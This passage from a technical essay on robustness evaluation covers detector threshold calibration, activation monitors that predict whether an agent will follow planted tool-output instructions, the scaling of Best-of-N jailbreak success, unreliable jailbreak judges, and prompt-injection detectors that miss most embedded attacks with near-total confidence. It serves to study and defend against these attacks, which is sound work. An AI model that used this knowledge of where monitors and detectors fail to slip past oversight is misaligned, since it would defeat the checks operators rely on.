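Each clean image has a 95% chance of scoring below the level that exactly 5% of clean images exceed, so all n images in a sample score below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. When that happens, even the highest score in the sample is too low to serve as the threshold, because more than 5% of clean images would exceed it. To be 95% confident of avoiding this, the operator needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. It is 0.051 at n = 58 and 0.048 at n = 59, so the minimum is 59 images. The minimum is 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification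 algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum as log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of breaking it.

With the minimum of 59 clean images, the threshold is the highest of their scores, which is usable but usually well above the level that 5% of clean images exceed. On the smooth pictures, this threshold would typically be about 2.27, and the detector would catch about 77% of attacks. With 1,000 clean smooth pictures, the operator could lower the threshold to about 1.76 with the same confidence and catch about 89%, close to the 91% possible with unlimited data.

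Using more groups takes more data. Setting one threshold for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes at least 59,000 clean images, 59 for each predicted class. If the operator has 95% confidence in the threshold for each of ten independent groups, confidence in all ten is only 60%, since 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. To be 95% confident in all ten, the operator would need at least 103 clean images in each group.

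### Calibrated thresholds on new data

These calculations assume that new clean inputs come from the same source as the old ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests activation monitors, which use a language model's internal signals to predict whether it is about to do something unsafe. In one experiment, a model used software tools whose output contained planted instructions, and the monitor predicted whether the model would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe runs.

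Gao used 100 cases to set a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%. For cases like those, the true rate was at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. On 75 new cases, the threshold produced 14 false alarms, a rate of 18.67%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, a rate this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the cases had probably changed. Collecting more of the old kind would not have helped.

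The stricter 5% threshold raised no false alarms on the new cases, but it caught only 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another version of the monitor had an AUROC of 92% but caught none of them. A separate experiment, with a model that used a web browser, had only 23 clean examples. A 10% limit needs at least 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao points out that the resulting false alarm rate of zero is not a success.

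False alarms also clustered by task. At the 5% threshold, a comparison monitor that read only the text had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the Slack messaging app, where both of its false alarms occurred. Several of the task groups had too few cases to fit a separate threshold for each.

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested thresholds for groups in surgical videos. In a gallbladder operation, a surgeon should have a clear view of the anatomy before clipping the duct and artery. Their software either confirms that the view is adequate or prompts the surgeon to check again. The threshold limits how often it confirms an inadequate view. Three experts rated each video. Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if the panel judged the view inadequate but one expert disagreed.

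One study compared three ways to set the threshold on 700 videos, each with a limit of 10%. Standard calibration applies the limit to the average. Group-wise conformal calibration finds a threshold for each group, including videos that experts disagree about and those from particular countries and equipment makers. It then applies the strictest threshold to every video, because nobody knows during an operation whether experts would disagree. The certified rule also requires 90% confidence that every limit holds.

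| | Standard | Group-wise | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmations, all inadequate views | 9.9% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| False confirmations, disputed videos | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Adequate views confirmed in time | 33.2% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Resampled calibrations that broke a limit | 100% | 32% | 1.6% |

Standard calibration met its target on average but was wrong twice as often on disputed videos. Group-wise calibration removed nearly all of that excess, but with it the software confirmed only about half as many adequate views in time. To see how much a single system could differ from the average, Xiang and colleagues drew 1,000 new calibration sets from the original videos. Group-wise calibration broke at least one limit in 32% of them, or in 19% with a second version of the software. Because these tests reuse the same videos, they illustrate the problem but don't measure how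 often it would occur in hospitals.

More accurate software wouldn't necessarily fix the average rule. Disputed videos were 27% of the inadequate ones. With the overall rate fixed at 10%, cutting false confirmations on the clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29%, because the threshold loosens until the overall rate is back at 10%.

### When the attacker can choose the group

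Nobody was trying to fool the surgical software, but an attacker can change which group an input falls into. With per-class thresholds, fooling the classifier changes the group. A picture of a cat that the classifier now labels a dog is checked against the threshold for dogs, and an attacker who can reach several wrong classes can choose the one with the most lenient threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far spread their attacked images evenly over the target classes, so their average results may be better than an operator would see against such an attacker.

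On the smooth and grainy pictures, fitting the threshold to the input could leave the operator worse off than using a shared threshold. Suppose an attacker makes a smooth picture pass for a grainy one without raising its detector score any further. The score under attack averages 3 and the threshold is now 3.645, so the detector catches 26% of these attacks, compared with 39% under the shared threshold.

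The operator could apply the lowest threshold to every picture, as Xiang and colleagues apply the strictest one to every video. The attacker would then gain nothing by moving a picture into another group, but a threshold of 1.645 would flag 64% of clean grainy pictures. Using the lower threshold only for pictures close to the border between groups would flag fewer clean pictures, but the operator would have to work out how far an attack within the budget could move a picture across that border.

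Groups based on a predictor of vulnerability, such as the logit margin, have the same weakness, because the detector measures the margin of the attacked image, not the original. Groups based on facts outside the image are safer. For example, a face-recognition gate can group pictures by the camera that took them, which an attacker can't change by altering pixels.

An attacker might also tamper with the clean examples. If the operator collects them from live traffic and sets the threshold at the highest of 59 scores, one attacked image among them can raise the threshold for the whole group. More generally, Vashagh and Razavi-Far note that detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them and tried to evade them.

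## Does the same unevenness appear in attacks on language models?

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply anyway. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack on the same request can fail once and then succeed. Researchers can therefore use p, the chance that one random attempt succeeds, to measure how easy a request, or prompt, is to attack. This chance varies widely between prompts, even on one model. It can be around one in ten for some prompts and so small for others that 10,000 attempts all fail.

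### Two prompts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has a weak prompt with p = 0.5 and a sturdy one with p = 0.001. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per prompt | Weak prompt | Sturdy prompt | Average | If both had p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
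| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The sturdy prompt usually survives 100 attempts, because nearly all of the 25% average single-attempt success rate came from the weak prompt. An evaluator who knows only that average would expect the attack to succeed on both prompts within that many attempts. For any given average, repeated attempts fail on a larger share of prompts when success rates vary between prompts than when they are equal.

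### How uneven prompts produce a power law

If each attempt on a single prompt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, halving every 69 attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported a much slower decline for the average over many prompts. The negative logarithm of the success rate after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ. When the success rate is high, this logarithm is almost equal to the failure rate. With b = 0.3, halving the logarithm takes about ten times as many attempts.

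Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential declines can add up to a power law. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of prompts is C·p^(b−1). If b is 1, the density is flat. If b is below 1, it rises steeply towards zero, so many prompts have a tiny p. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ · C·p^(b−1) dp

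When k is large, only prompts with a very small p contribute, and for them (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns p^(b−1) dp into k⁻ᵇ·u^(b−1) du, so the integral becomes

C·k⁻ᵇ · ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ

Γ(b), the gamma function evaluated at b, does not depend on k, so the failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ. After k attempts, the attack has succeeded on most prompts with p well above 1/k but not on most with p well below it, so the failure rate follows the share of prompts with p below about 1/k.

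Suppose the share of prompts with p below x is √x, which corresponds to b = 0.5. Then 10% of prompts have a p below 0.01, and 1% have a p below 0.0001. The average failure rate is about 8.9% after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000, so making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the failure rate only by a factor of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, and each prompt has a fixed p, the density of prompts near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b−1).

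### The 159 prompts

They tested this on data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which covered 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts on each. The table gives the fitted exponents for five 2024 models and the success rates calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | Exponent b | Success after 100 attempts | Success after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
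| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 14% | 55% |

The measured values of p fitted a Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible curve that can be concentrated near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had to let the curve's upper limit fall well below 1, because on most models even the prompts that were easiest to attack had a p of only about 0.01 or 0.1.

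Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception. Every prompt succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no group of prompts had a p near zero, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The jailbreak data support this account less directly than the theorem might suggest. The attackers stopped working on a prompt after its first success. If that came on attempt 500, p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.006. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated each prompt's curve from its counts of successes and attempts, using a formula that treats all attempts as interchangeable and so can't show whether p changed along the way. Their cleaner evidence comes from 128 mathematics problems, for which other researchers had drawn 10,000 independent attempts each. The same pattern appeared in those data, and two ways of estimating b agreed more closely.

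### Predicting many attempts from a few

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the spread of p to predict how a model would fare against a persistent attacker. They assumed that p follows a beta distribution, another distribution that can concentrate near zero, and estimated its shape from 100 attempts on each of the 159 prompts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

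A simpler method, which uses each prompt's observed success rate over 100 attempts, was wrong by 12 points. It sets p = 0 for any prompt with no successes, which implies that further attempts will never succeed, although p could be as high as 3%.

Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks worked better depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of prompts and the other on 75.2%. Similarly, the robustness curves of the two MNIST networks crossed, so which network looked more robust depended on the budget at which they were compared.

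### When the sturdiest prompt takes over

Every real test set has a prompt that is hardest to attack. After enough attempts, attacks have succeeded on all the others, and the average failure rate is the hardest prompt's (1 − p)ᵏ divided by the number of prompts. This falls exponentially, so the power law no longer holds. In the two-prompt example, this happens after about ten attempts, when the average failure rate becomes 0.999ᵏ / 2.

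We can estimate when the switch should happen. If the share of prompts with p below x is xᵇ, the most resistant of n prompts typically has a p of about n^(−1/b), so the power law lasts for roughly n^(1/b) attempts. For 159 prompts, that is about 159 attempts if b = 1, 25,000 if b = 0.5 and 20 million if b = 0.3. A test that stops at 10,000 attempts could therefore miss the switch on most of the models in the table above.

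Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, observed the switch on small open models, using 400 prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and up to 10,000 attempts on each. On one model with 3 billion parameters, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to about 2 after a few hundred, then to around 100 once the most resistant prompt dominated the average. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the prompts, the curves for smaller subsets left the common curve after fewer attempts, so the timing of the switch depends on how many prompts the evaluator tested.

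Biroli also argues that the exponent is not constant, because p roughly follows a log-normal distribution. Very small values of p are then rarer than any power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising. Biroli fitted this model on up to 100 variants of each prompt and used it to predict the failure rate at 10,000. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already reported that GPT-4o's curve bent slightly away from a power law.

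Bosman and colleagues found the same log-normal shape for critical ε on ordinary MNIST networks. The data are thinnest for the most fragile images and the most robust prompts.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, think the switch can also reflect a real difference between attacks. In their model, the average follows a power law if some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, and an exponential if p has a minimum above zero. Without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B had many prompts with a p near zero. Under a strong attack, even its most resistant prompts had a p of about 0.1, so they had about a 0.003% chance of resisting 100 attempts.

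A finite test can't easily distinguish a true minimum from a shortage of sturdy prompts. Testing more prompts would help, because the switch should stop moving to later attempts only if there is a true minimum. In Biroli's test, the switch was still moving as the subsets grew, but the test covered at most 400 prompts.

### Who decides that an attempt succeeded?

An image classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but whether a jailbreak worked depends on whether the answer is judged harmful, usually by another model. Biroli gave the same answers to two judges, and one flagged 4.4% of them while the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit, human readers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

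A judge's mistakes matter more when an attack is repeated. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a prompt whose true success probability p is zero has a 63% chance of at least one false "success" in 100 attempts, which would make it look vulnerable to repeated attacks.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, without any attack and collected 100 answers to each. With a single answer per request, none succeeded under any of three judges. Over 100 answers, the success rate was 100% under a check that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, 50% under a stricter language-model judge and about 42% in an informal manual check. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

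The experiment shows that small chances add up, but it provides little evidence about unevenness. If every request had a 0.7% chance of succeeding on each answer, about half of them would succeed within 100 answers, and there would be a 70% chance that none of the 50 requests succeeded on the first answer.

Which prompts seem hard to attack can also depend on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an attack on Mistral-7B that was run with 36 different settings. The best setting succeeded on 81% of 100 HarmBench prompts, about five times the average for all settings, but at least one setting succeeded on every prompt. Part of the increase from 81% to 100% may come from having 36 attempts instead of one.

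### Detectors that miss with confidence

Operators also use detectors to protect language models from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as an email or a web page. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors that score how likely a text is to be an attack, from 0 to 1. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of clean standalone prompts, and used that threshold for every type of attack. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed.

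| Type of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, large | Prompt-Guard-2, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Injections as standalone prompts | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful content inserted in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instruction in a document that changes the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors' confidence hardly varied. Biswas averaged one minus the detector's score over the attacks it missed, so an average of 1 means the detector was certain that they were all harmless. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. Biswas calls it severity, although it measures neither how small a change is enough for an attack to succeed nor how much harm the attack does.

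The low thresholds partly guarantee this result. The large Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed must have scored below 0.004, and its average confidence that the missed attacks were benign must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that missed attacks scored between 0.001 and 0.007 on average, at most half the thresholds. An operator who sends only borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore let most of these attacks through.

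Biswas ran 210 injections against two small language models, and about 42% of them worked. The attacks that scored too low for the detectors to catch worked about as often as the ones they caught.

A pooled average can hide poor calibration on attacks. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores are from the true frequency of attacks. For harmful content in documents, the large Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error stayed low because attacks were only 7% of that test.

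Separate thresholds worked for the smooth and grainy pictures but helped little here. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of clean documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of the task-changing instructions and the large Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96%. ProtectAI-v2 had flagged 40% of the clean documents at its original threshold, and its scores barely separated clean documents from attacked ones. Its AUROC on these attacks was 42%, worse than guessing.

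Biswas also used a general language model as a detector by asking it whether each text contained an injection. At its original threshold, it missed 81% of the task-changing instructions and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents. Its AUROC was 91%, so a new threshold should help here. If the scores for clean documents and attacks follow bell curves of equal width, accepting a 5% false positive rate would let it catch about 60% of these attacks.

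All the document attacks come from one collection (60 insert harmful content and 150 change the task), so the rates could differ on other documents.

### No distance between texts

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of critical ε. An evaluator can change a pixel by 1/255 and be confident that the picture still shows the same thing, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can count changed letters or words, but no count reliably measures how much the meaning changed. Without an accepted distance, researchers can't clearly define the smallest change that works or prove that no smaller one exists. Even where researchers have chosen a measure of change for text classifiers, Raina and Gales found that two attacks ranked the same texts very differently.

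For images, the measure closest to p is probabilistic robustness, the chance of surviving a random perturbation. Both depend on how the evaluator draws the random changes. An image can have high probabilistic robustness despite one harmful perturbation very close by, just as a prompt with a tiny p can have a wording that works nearly every time. Random attempts would seldom find that wording, but an attacker who learns from each failure might. The formula (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't cover such an attacker because p changes between attempts, so Biroli excludes these attacks from the model.

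As with images, an attacker who can choose the input will use the weakest one, while an attacker who needs an answer to one particular request is limited by that request's p. The power law describes the average over a fixed list of prompts, not the results of either attacker. After many attempts, that average depends almost entirely on the prompts that are hardest to attack.

An operator also has more control over the number of attempts than over the size of a perturbation, at least where attackers can't easily open new accounts. In the two-prompt example, a limit of ten attempts keeps the attacker's chance of success at 1% on the sturdy prompt, but it is still 99.9% on the weak one.

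## What should a robustness evaluation report?

An operator wants to know how the model would perform on their kind of images at the perturbation budget an attacker could use. Most of this can come from one file with a row for each test image. Each row should give the image's identifier and class, whether the model classified it correctly before any attack, and the size of the smallest successful perturbation any attack found. If the evaluator ran a verifier, the row should also give the largest perturbation size it proved safe. Readers can draw the robustness–perturbation curve from this file, but the curve alone doesn't show which image each distance belongs to.

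### The per-image file

For a strong model, finding the smallest successful perturbation for every image often takes less than twice as much compute as testing one budget, and it gives the distances needed to plot the whole robustness curve. The largest ensemble from Scionis and colleagues uses 12,000 passes per image to find these perturbations. At the standard L∞ budgets, AutoAttack used 6,691 passes per image on one of the strongest of their 13 unseen models. It used only 192 on the weakest, because it stops working on an image once it has broken it.

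Evaluators can also stop early. More attack effort can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model without running the remaining passes. This assumes that the older model's curve is about right, but a stronger attack could lower it too.

Publishing the list of images takes almost no effort and makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose model A withstands an attack on 540 of 1,000 images and model B on 570. If two teams used separate random samples, they couldn't distinguish that 3-point gap from chance. Now suppose they used the same images, and B withstood the attack on 60 images that broke A, while A withstood it on only 30 that broke B. If the models were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

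### Intervals over images and training runs

The confidence interval a report needs depends on its claim. A company selling one trained model needs an interval that reflects variation across images, since the buyer's images will differ from the test set. A researcher who claims that a training method works also needs several training runs. Le and Cao ask for confidence intervals on certified robustness. They reject the argument that a developer can train several copies and keep the best, because they think this makes the random seed another setting to tune after seeing the results. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the copy on one set of images and reporting its robustness on another.

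Each extra run requires more training and verification, but a few runs leave the average very uncertain. With a standard deviation of 6 points, typical of Le and Cao's models for finding frost on Mars, the average of three runs is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the average of ten by about 4. Evaluations limited to a few runs should at least report how the median critical ε varied between them, because the median changes less abruptly than a percentage measured at a budget where the curve is steep.

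### The most fragile images and classes

The median critical ε describes a typical image. An attacker who can choose among many images will use the fragile ones, so the report should also give a low quantile, such as the value below which the most fragile 5% of images fall. Estimating a low quantile takes more images than estimating the median. With 100 images, a 95% confidence interval for the 5% quantile runs from the second-smallest to the eleventh-smallest value.

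The weakest class matters for the same reason, and measuring it takes even more data. Shah and colleagues bound the error in class scores. With ten classes and 1,000 images in each, every score is within 0.069 of its true value, with 95% confidence, on a scale that runs up to 1.25. For robust accuracy, the same inequality gives an error of up to 5.5 percentage points. This rises to 17 points with 100 images per class, and to 33 points with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images in each.

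An evaluator who runs a long attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images learns a lot about the curve but little about the worst class. A sensible compromise is to run the long attack on 1,000 random images and an ordinary fixed-budget attack on all 10,000. On ImageNet, reporting the average over the weakest 50 classes makes more sense than reporting the single weakest class. The evaluator should pick those classes using half the images and measure them on the other half, because the classes that look weakest do so partly by chance.

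### Smoothed classifiers

For randomized smoothing, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, the probability that the network correctly classifies a noisy copy of an image, estimated from many copies, such as 100,000. Evaluators already count these correct answers to calculate certified radii, so publishing the counts takes no extra compute.

Readers can then work out the certified accuracy at any radius. Apart from sampling error, the certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images with a p_A of at least Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.84 for a radius of 0.5 and 0.98 for a radius of 1.0. One model is better than another at every radius if a larger share of its images reaches each value of p_A between 0.5 and 1. Unlike a ranking by average radius, this comparison doesn't reverse when the evaluator draws more noisy copies.

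When everyone uses the same number of copies, Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy across all noise levels at each radius. This is fair to a training method, but an operator has to deploy one model, and there may be no single model that achieves all the figures. With plain training on CIFAR-10, the σ = 0.25 model has the best result at radius 0.25, 66.7%, but certifies nothing at radius 1.5. The σ = 1 model has the best result at radius 1.5, 13.1%, but gets only 44.1% at radius 0.25.

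### Detectors

Developers should report a detector's false positive rate and detection rate at the threshold they deploy, broken down by predicted class, image type and fragility. To measure fragility, they can sort the images by the size of the smallest successful perturbation and divide them into fifths. They should then attack each image twice, once with the smallest perturbation that works and once with the full budget, because a small perturbation can leave too little trace to detect.

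Reporting results for each group mainly requires more clean images. Measuring a 5% false positive rate to within 2 points takes about 460 clean images per group. Ten classes, three image types and five levels of fragility make 150 combinations, which would need nearly 70,000 images. Separate tables for class, image type and fragility need far fewer, because every image counts once in each table. But they can miss a problem confined to one combination, such as fragile night photographs of dogs.

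### Comparing two models

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Bosman and colleagues used to check for log-normal shapes, can also compare two models. The gap it measures is then the largest difference in robust accuracy at any budget, counting only images that each model classifies correctly without an attack. If n images give one curve and m give the other, the difference is significant at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about

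1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

That is 19 points for two sets of 100 images and 6 points for two sets of 1,000.

Two of the small networks that Bosman and colleagues tested on MNIST training images have robustness curves that cross. One, described earlier, was robust on 93% of its images at a budget of 0.012 and 66% at 0.04. The other was robust on all of its images at 0.012 but only 49% at 0.04. These gaps of 7 and 17 points are both smaller than the 19 points the test needs to separate the networks, although the gap at some other budget might be large enough.

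As with the log-normal fits, the test can miss differences at the fragile end. With about 100 images, the 7-point gap at 0.012 means that about seven images failed on one network and none on the other. If the networks were equally fragile, all seven failures would occur on the same network about 1.6% of the time, the same chance as seven coin flips all matching. The difference is probably real, and comparing the same images at a budget chosen in advance detects it, but the general test does not.

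If attackers can pick their images, the operator should prefer the model whose curve starts to fall later. Otherwise, the better choice is the model whose curve is higher at the attacker's budget. The operator can ignore places where the curves cross at budgets no attacker could use.

VERONA, an open Python package, automates much of this work. According to ADA Research Group's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework*, one script can test several networks on many images over a range of perturbation sizes. VERONA searches those sizes to estimate each image's critical ε, and the estimates form the robustness distribution. The package runs attacks, including PGD and optionally AutoAttack, and a separate plug-in adds four verifiers. Users can look for any misclassification or for one particular wrong class, which helps when some mistakes do more harm than others. ADA Research Group's *How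 to guides* show how to add another verifier with one short function.

A distribution made with attacks consists of upper bounds, so users shouldn't compare it with one made with a verifier. The maintainers tested VERONA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. The software is convenient, but it doesn't make the verifiers any faster on larger networks.

### The case for one number

A leaderboard ranks models, but two models can't be ranked by their curves alone if the curves cross. Architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the most promising, also requires a sortable score. Researchers will therefore keep using single-number summaries, some of which are better than others.

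In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed a low quantile of critical ε as a measure of robustness. The user chooses a tolerated share of failures, such as 5%, and the margin is the largest perturbation size at which no more than that share of images can fail. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is the share of images that hold at a fixed perturbation size. They argue that quality engineers routinely choose a tolerated failure rate, while choosing an acceptable ε takes specialist knowledge.

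They estimate the margin in two ways. The first sorts the values and finds the positions that bracket the quantile, as in the 100-image example above. The second assumes that critical ε is log-normal, so the 5% point is e^(μ − 1.645s), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its logarithm. For the nine-layer MNIST network described earlier, with a median of 0.064, this formula gives about 0.028.

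Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three ordinary MNIST networks. They drew 1,000 samples of each size, with sizes ranging from 10 to 850 critical ε values. The log-normal method reliably identified the more robust of two networks with about 100 images, while sorting needed at least 200. At the speeds given earlier, the extra 100 images would take nearly eight days per network. When there were too few images, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals rather than picking the wrong network. With fewer than 20 images, however, sorting often judged one of two equally robust networks to be more robust. This is unsurprising because there is a 36% chance that all 20 images in a sample lie above the true 5% point.

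The log-normal method held up even on the one of Bosman and colleagues' 12 networks whose values had failed the test for a log-normal shape. But that shape mostly disappeared after adversarial training, so the method's compute savings are least trustworthy for networks built to resist attacks. Kielhöfer and colleagues also recommend adding images until the two intervals separate. Rechecking after every few images raises the chance of declaring a false winner, and they don't correct for it.

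A margin doesn't show how fragile the images below it are. On the nine-layer network, the weakest recorded image had a critical ε of 0.003, about a ninth of the estimated margin. A margin also doesn't show how robust the images above the quantile are. Kielhöfer and colleagues found that the two networks with crossing curves had equal margins at 5%, although the networks were 17 points apart at a budget of 0.04 in Bosman and colleagues' sample.

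Scionis and colleagues instead use the area under the robustness–perturbation curve, which avoids choosing a perturbation budget. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides a model's area by that of a hypothetical best model, which resists attacks on each image as well as the best real model in the comparison does. But the area under the curve equals the average smallest perturbation that fools the model, counting images it already misclassifies as zero. DOI therefore ranks models by a mean, which a few very robust images can raise.

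At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model resisted attack on 70.3% of images and another on 58.9%. The second model still had a slightly higher DOI score, 60.4% against 59.5%, because its robustness falls more slowly at larger budgets. An operator who expects only small perturbations would choose the wrong model by following the DOI. Rankings also depend on the norm. The model with the best L∞ score ranked 16th of 20 under L2.

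| Single number | What the user chooses | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | A budget | How close the surviving images came to failing, and how easily the others failed |
| Robustness margin | A tolerated share of failures | How fragile the images below it are, and everything above it |
| DOI | The models to compare with | Whether the model is strong at small budgets or only at large ones |
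| Average minus a penalty for unequal classes | The size of the penalty | Which class is weak, and how weak |

The last row is the score Shah and colleagues used to re-rank their CIFAR-10 models. It was negative for all five of their ImageNet models, between −0.07 and −0.28, because the gaps were more than twice as large as the averages. The score can still rank models, but a negative value can't be read as an amount of robustness.

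### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act doesn't require per-input results. Besides the overall robustness figure, Article 13 requires providers to state, where appropriate, how a high-risk system performs for specific groups of people. For a face-recognition system, that could mean reporting results for each group. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the European Commission is meant to encourage others to develop.

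RobustBench doesn't publish whole curves, but Scionis and colleagues opened a benchmark this year that provides them under four norms. Shah and colleagues would also require every class to reach a minimum score. Neither group asks evaluators to publish the result for each image, and neither do Le and Cao or Sun and colleagues, even though most of what all four groups recommend depends on those results.

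### A report on ten images

The table shows the per-image file for an invented model that classifies pictures as cats, dogs or cars. Perturbation sizes are L∞ norms in units of 1/255, and the last column gives the detector's decision on the smallest successful attack.

| Image | Class | Correct before attack? | Smallest change that worked | Proved safe up to | Clean image flagged? | Attack flagged? |
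|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | no | – | – | no | – |
| 2 | Cat | yes | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | Cat | yes | 3 | 2 | no | no |
| 4 | Dog | yes | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | Dog | yes | 6 | 4 | no | yes |
| 6 | Dog | yes | 9 | 5 | no | yes |
| 7 | Car | yes | 7 | 6 | no | no |
| 8 | Car | yes | 10 | 5 | no | yes |
| 9 | Car | yes | 12 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 10 | Car | yes | 16 | 7 | no | yes |

Three sentences should accompany it:

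> The model classified nine of the ten images correctly without an attack. A verifier confirmed that six stayed correct under all changes of up to 4/255. At most four stayed correct under changes of up to 8/255, and the verifier confirmed none of them. All four cars and two of the three dogs withstood changes of up to 4/255, but no cat did. At the deployed threshold, the detector flagged one of ten clean images and five of nine attacks, but none of the three attacks of 3/255 or less. With ten images and one training run, the true robust accuracy at 4/255 could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

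A leaderboard at 8/255 would report only a robust accuracy of 40% for this file, and that figure is an upper limit. The average smallest change, counting image 1 as zero, is 6.6 steps. If further training raised the smallest change for image 10 from 16 steps to 26, the average would rise to 7.6, but robust accuracy at 8/255 would stay the same and the cats would be as easy to attack as before. The evaluator shouldn't quote a 5th-percentile margin from ten images, because there is a 60% chance that all ten lie above the true 5th percentile.
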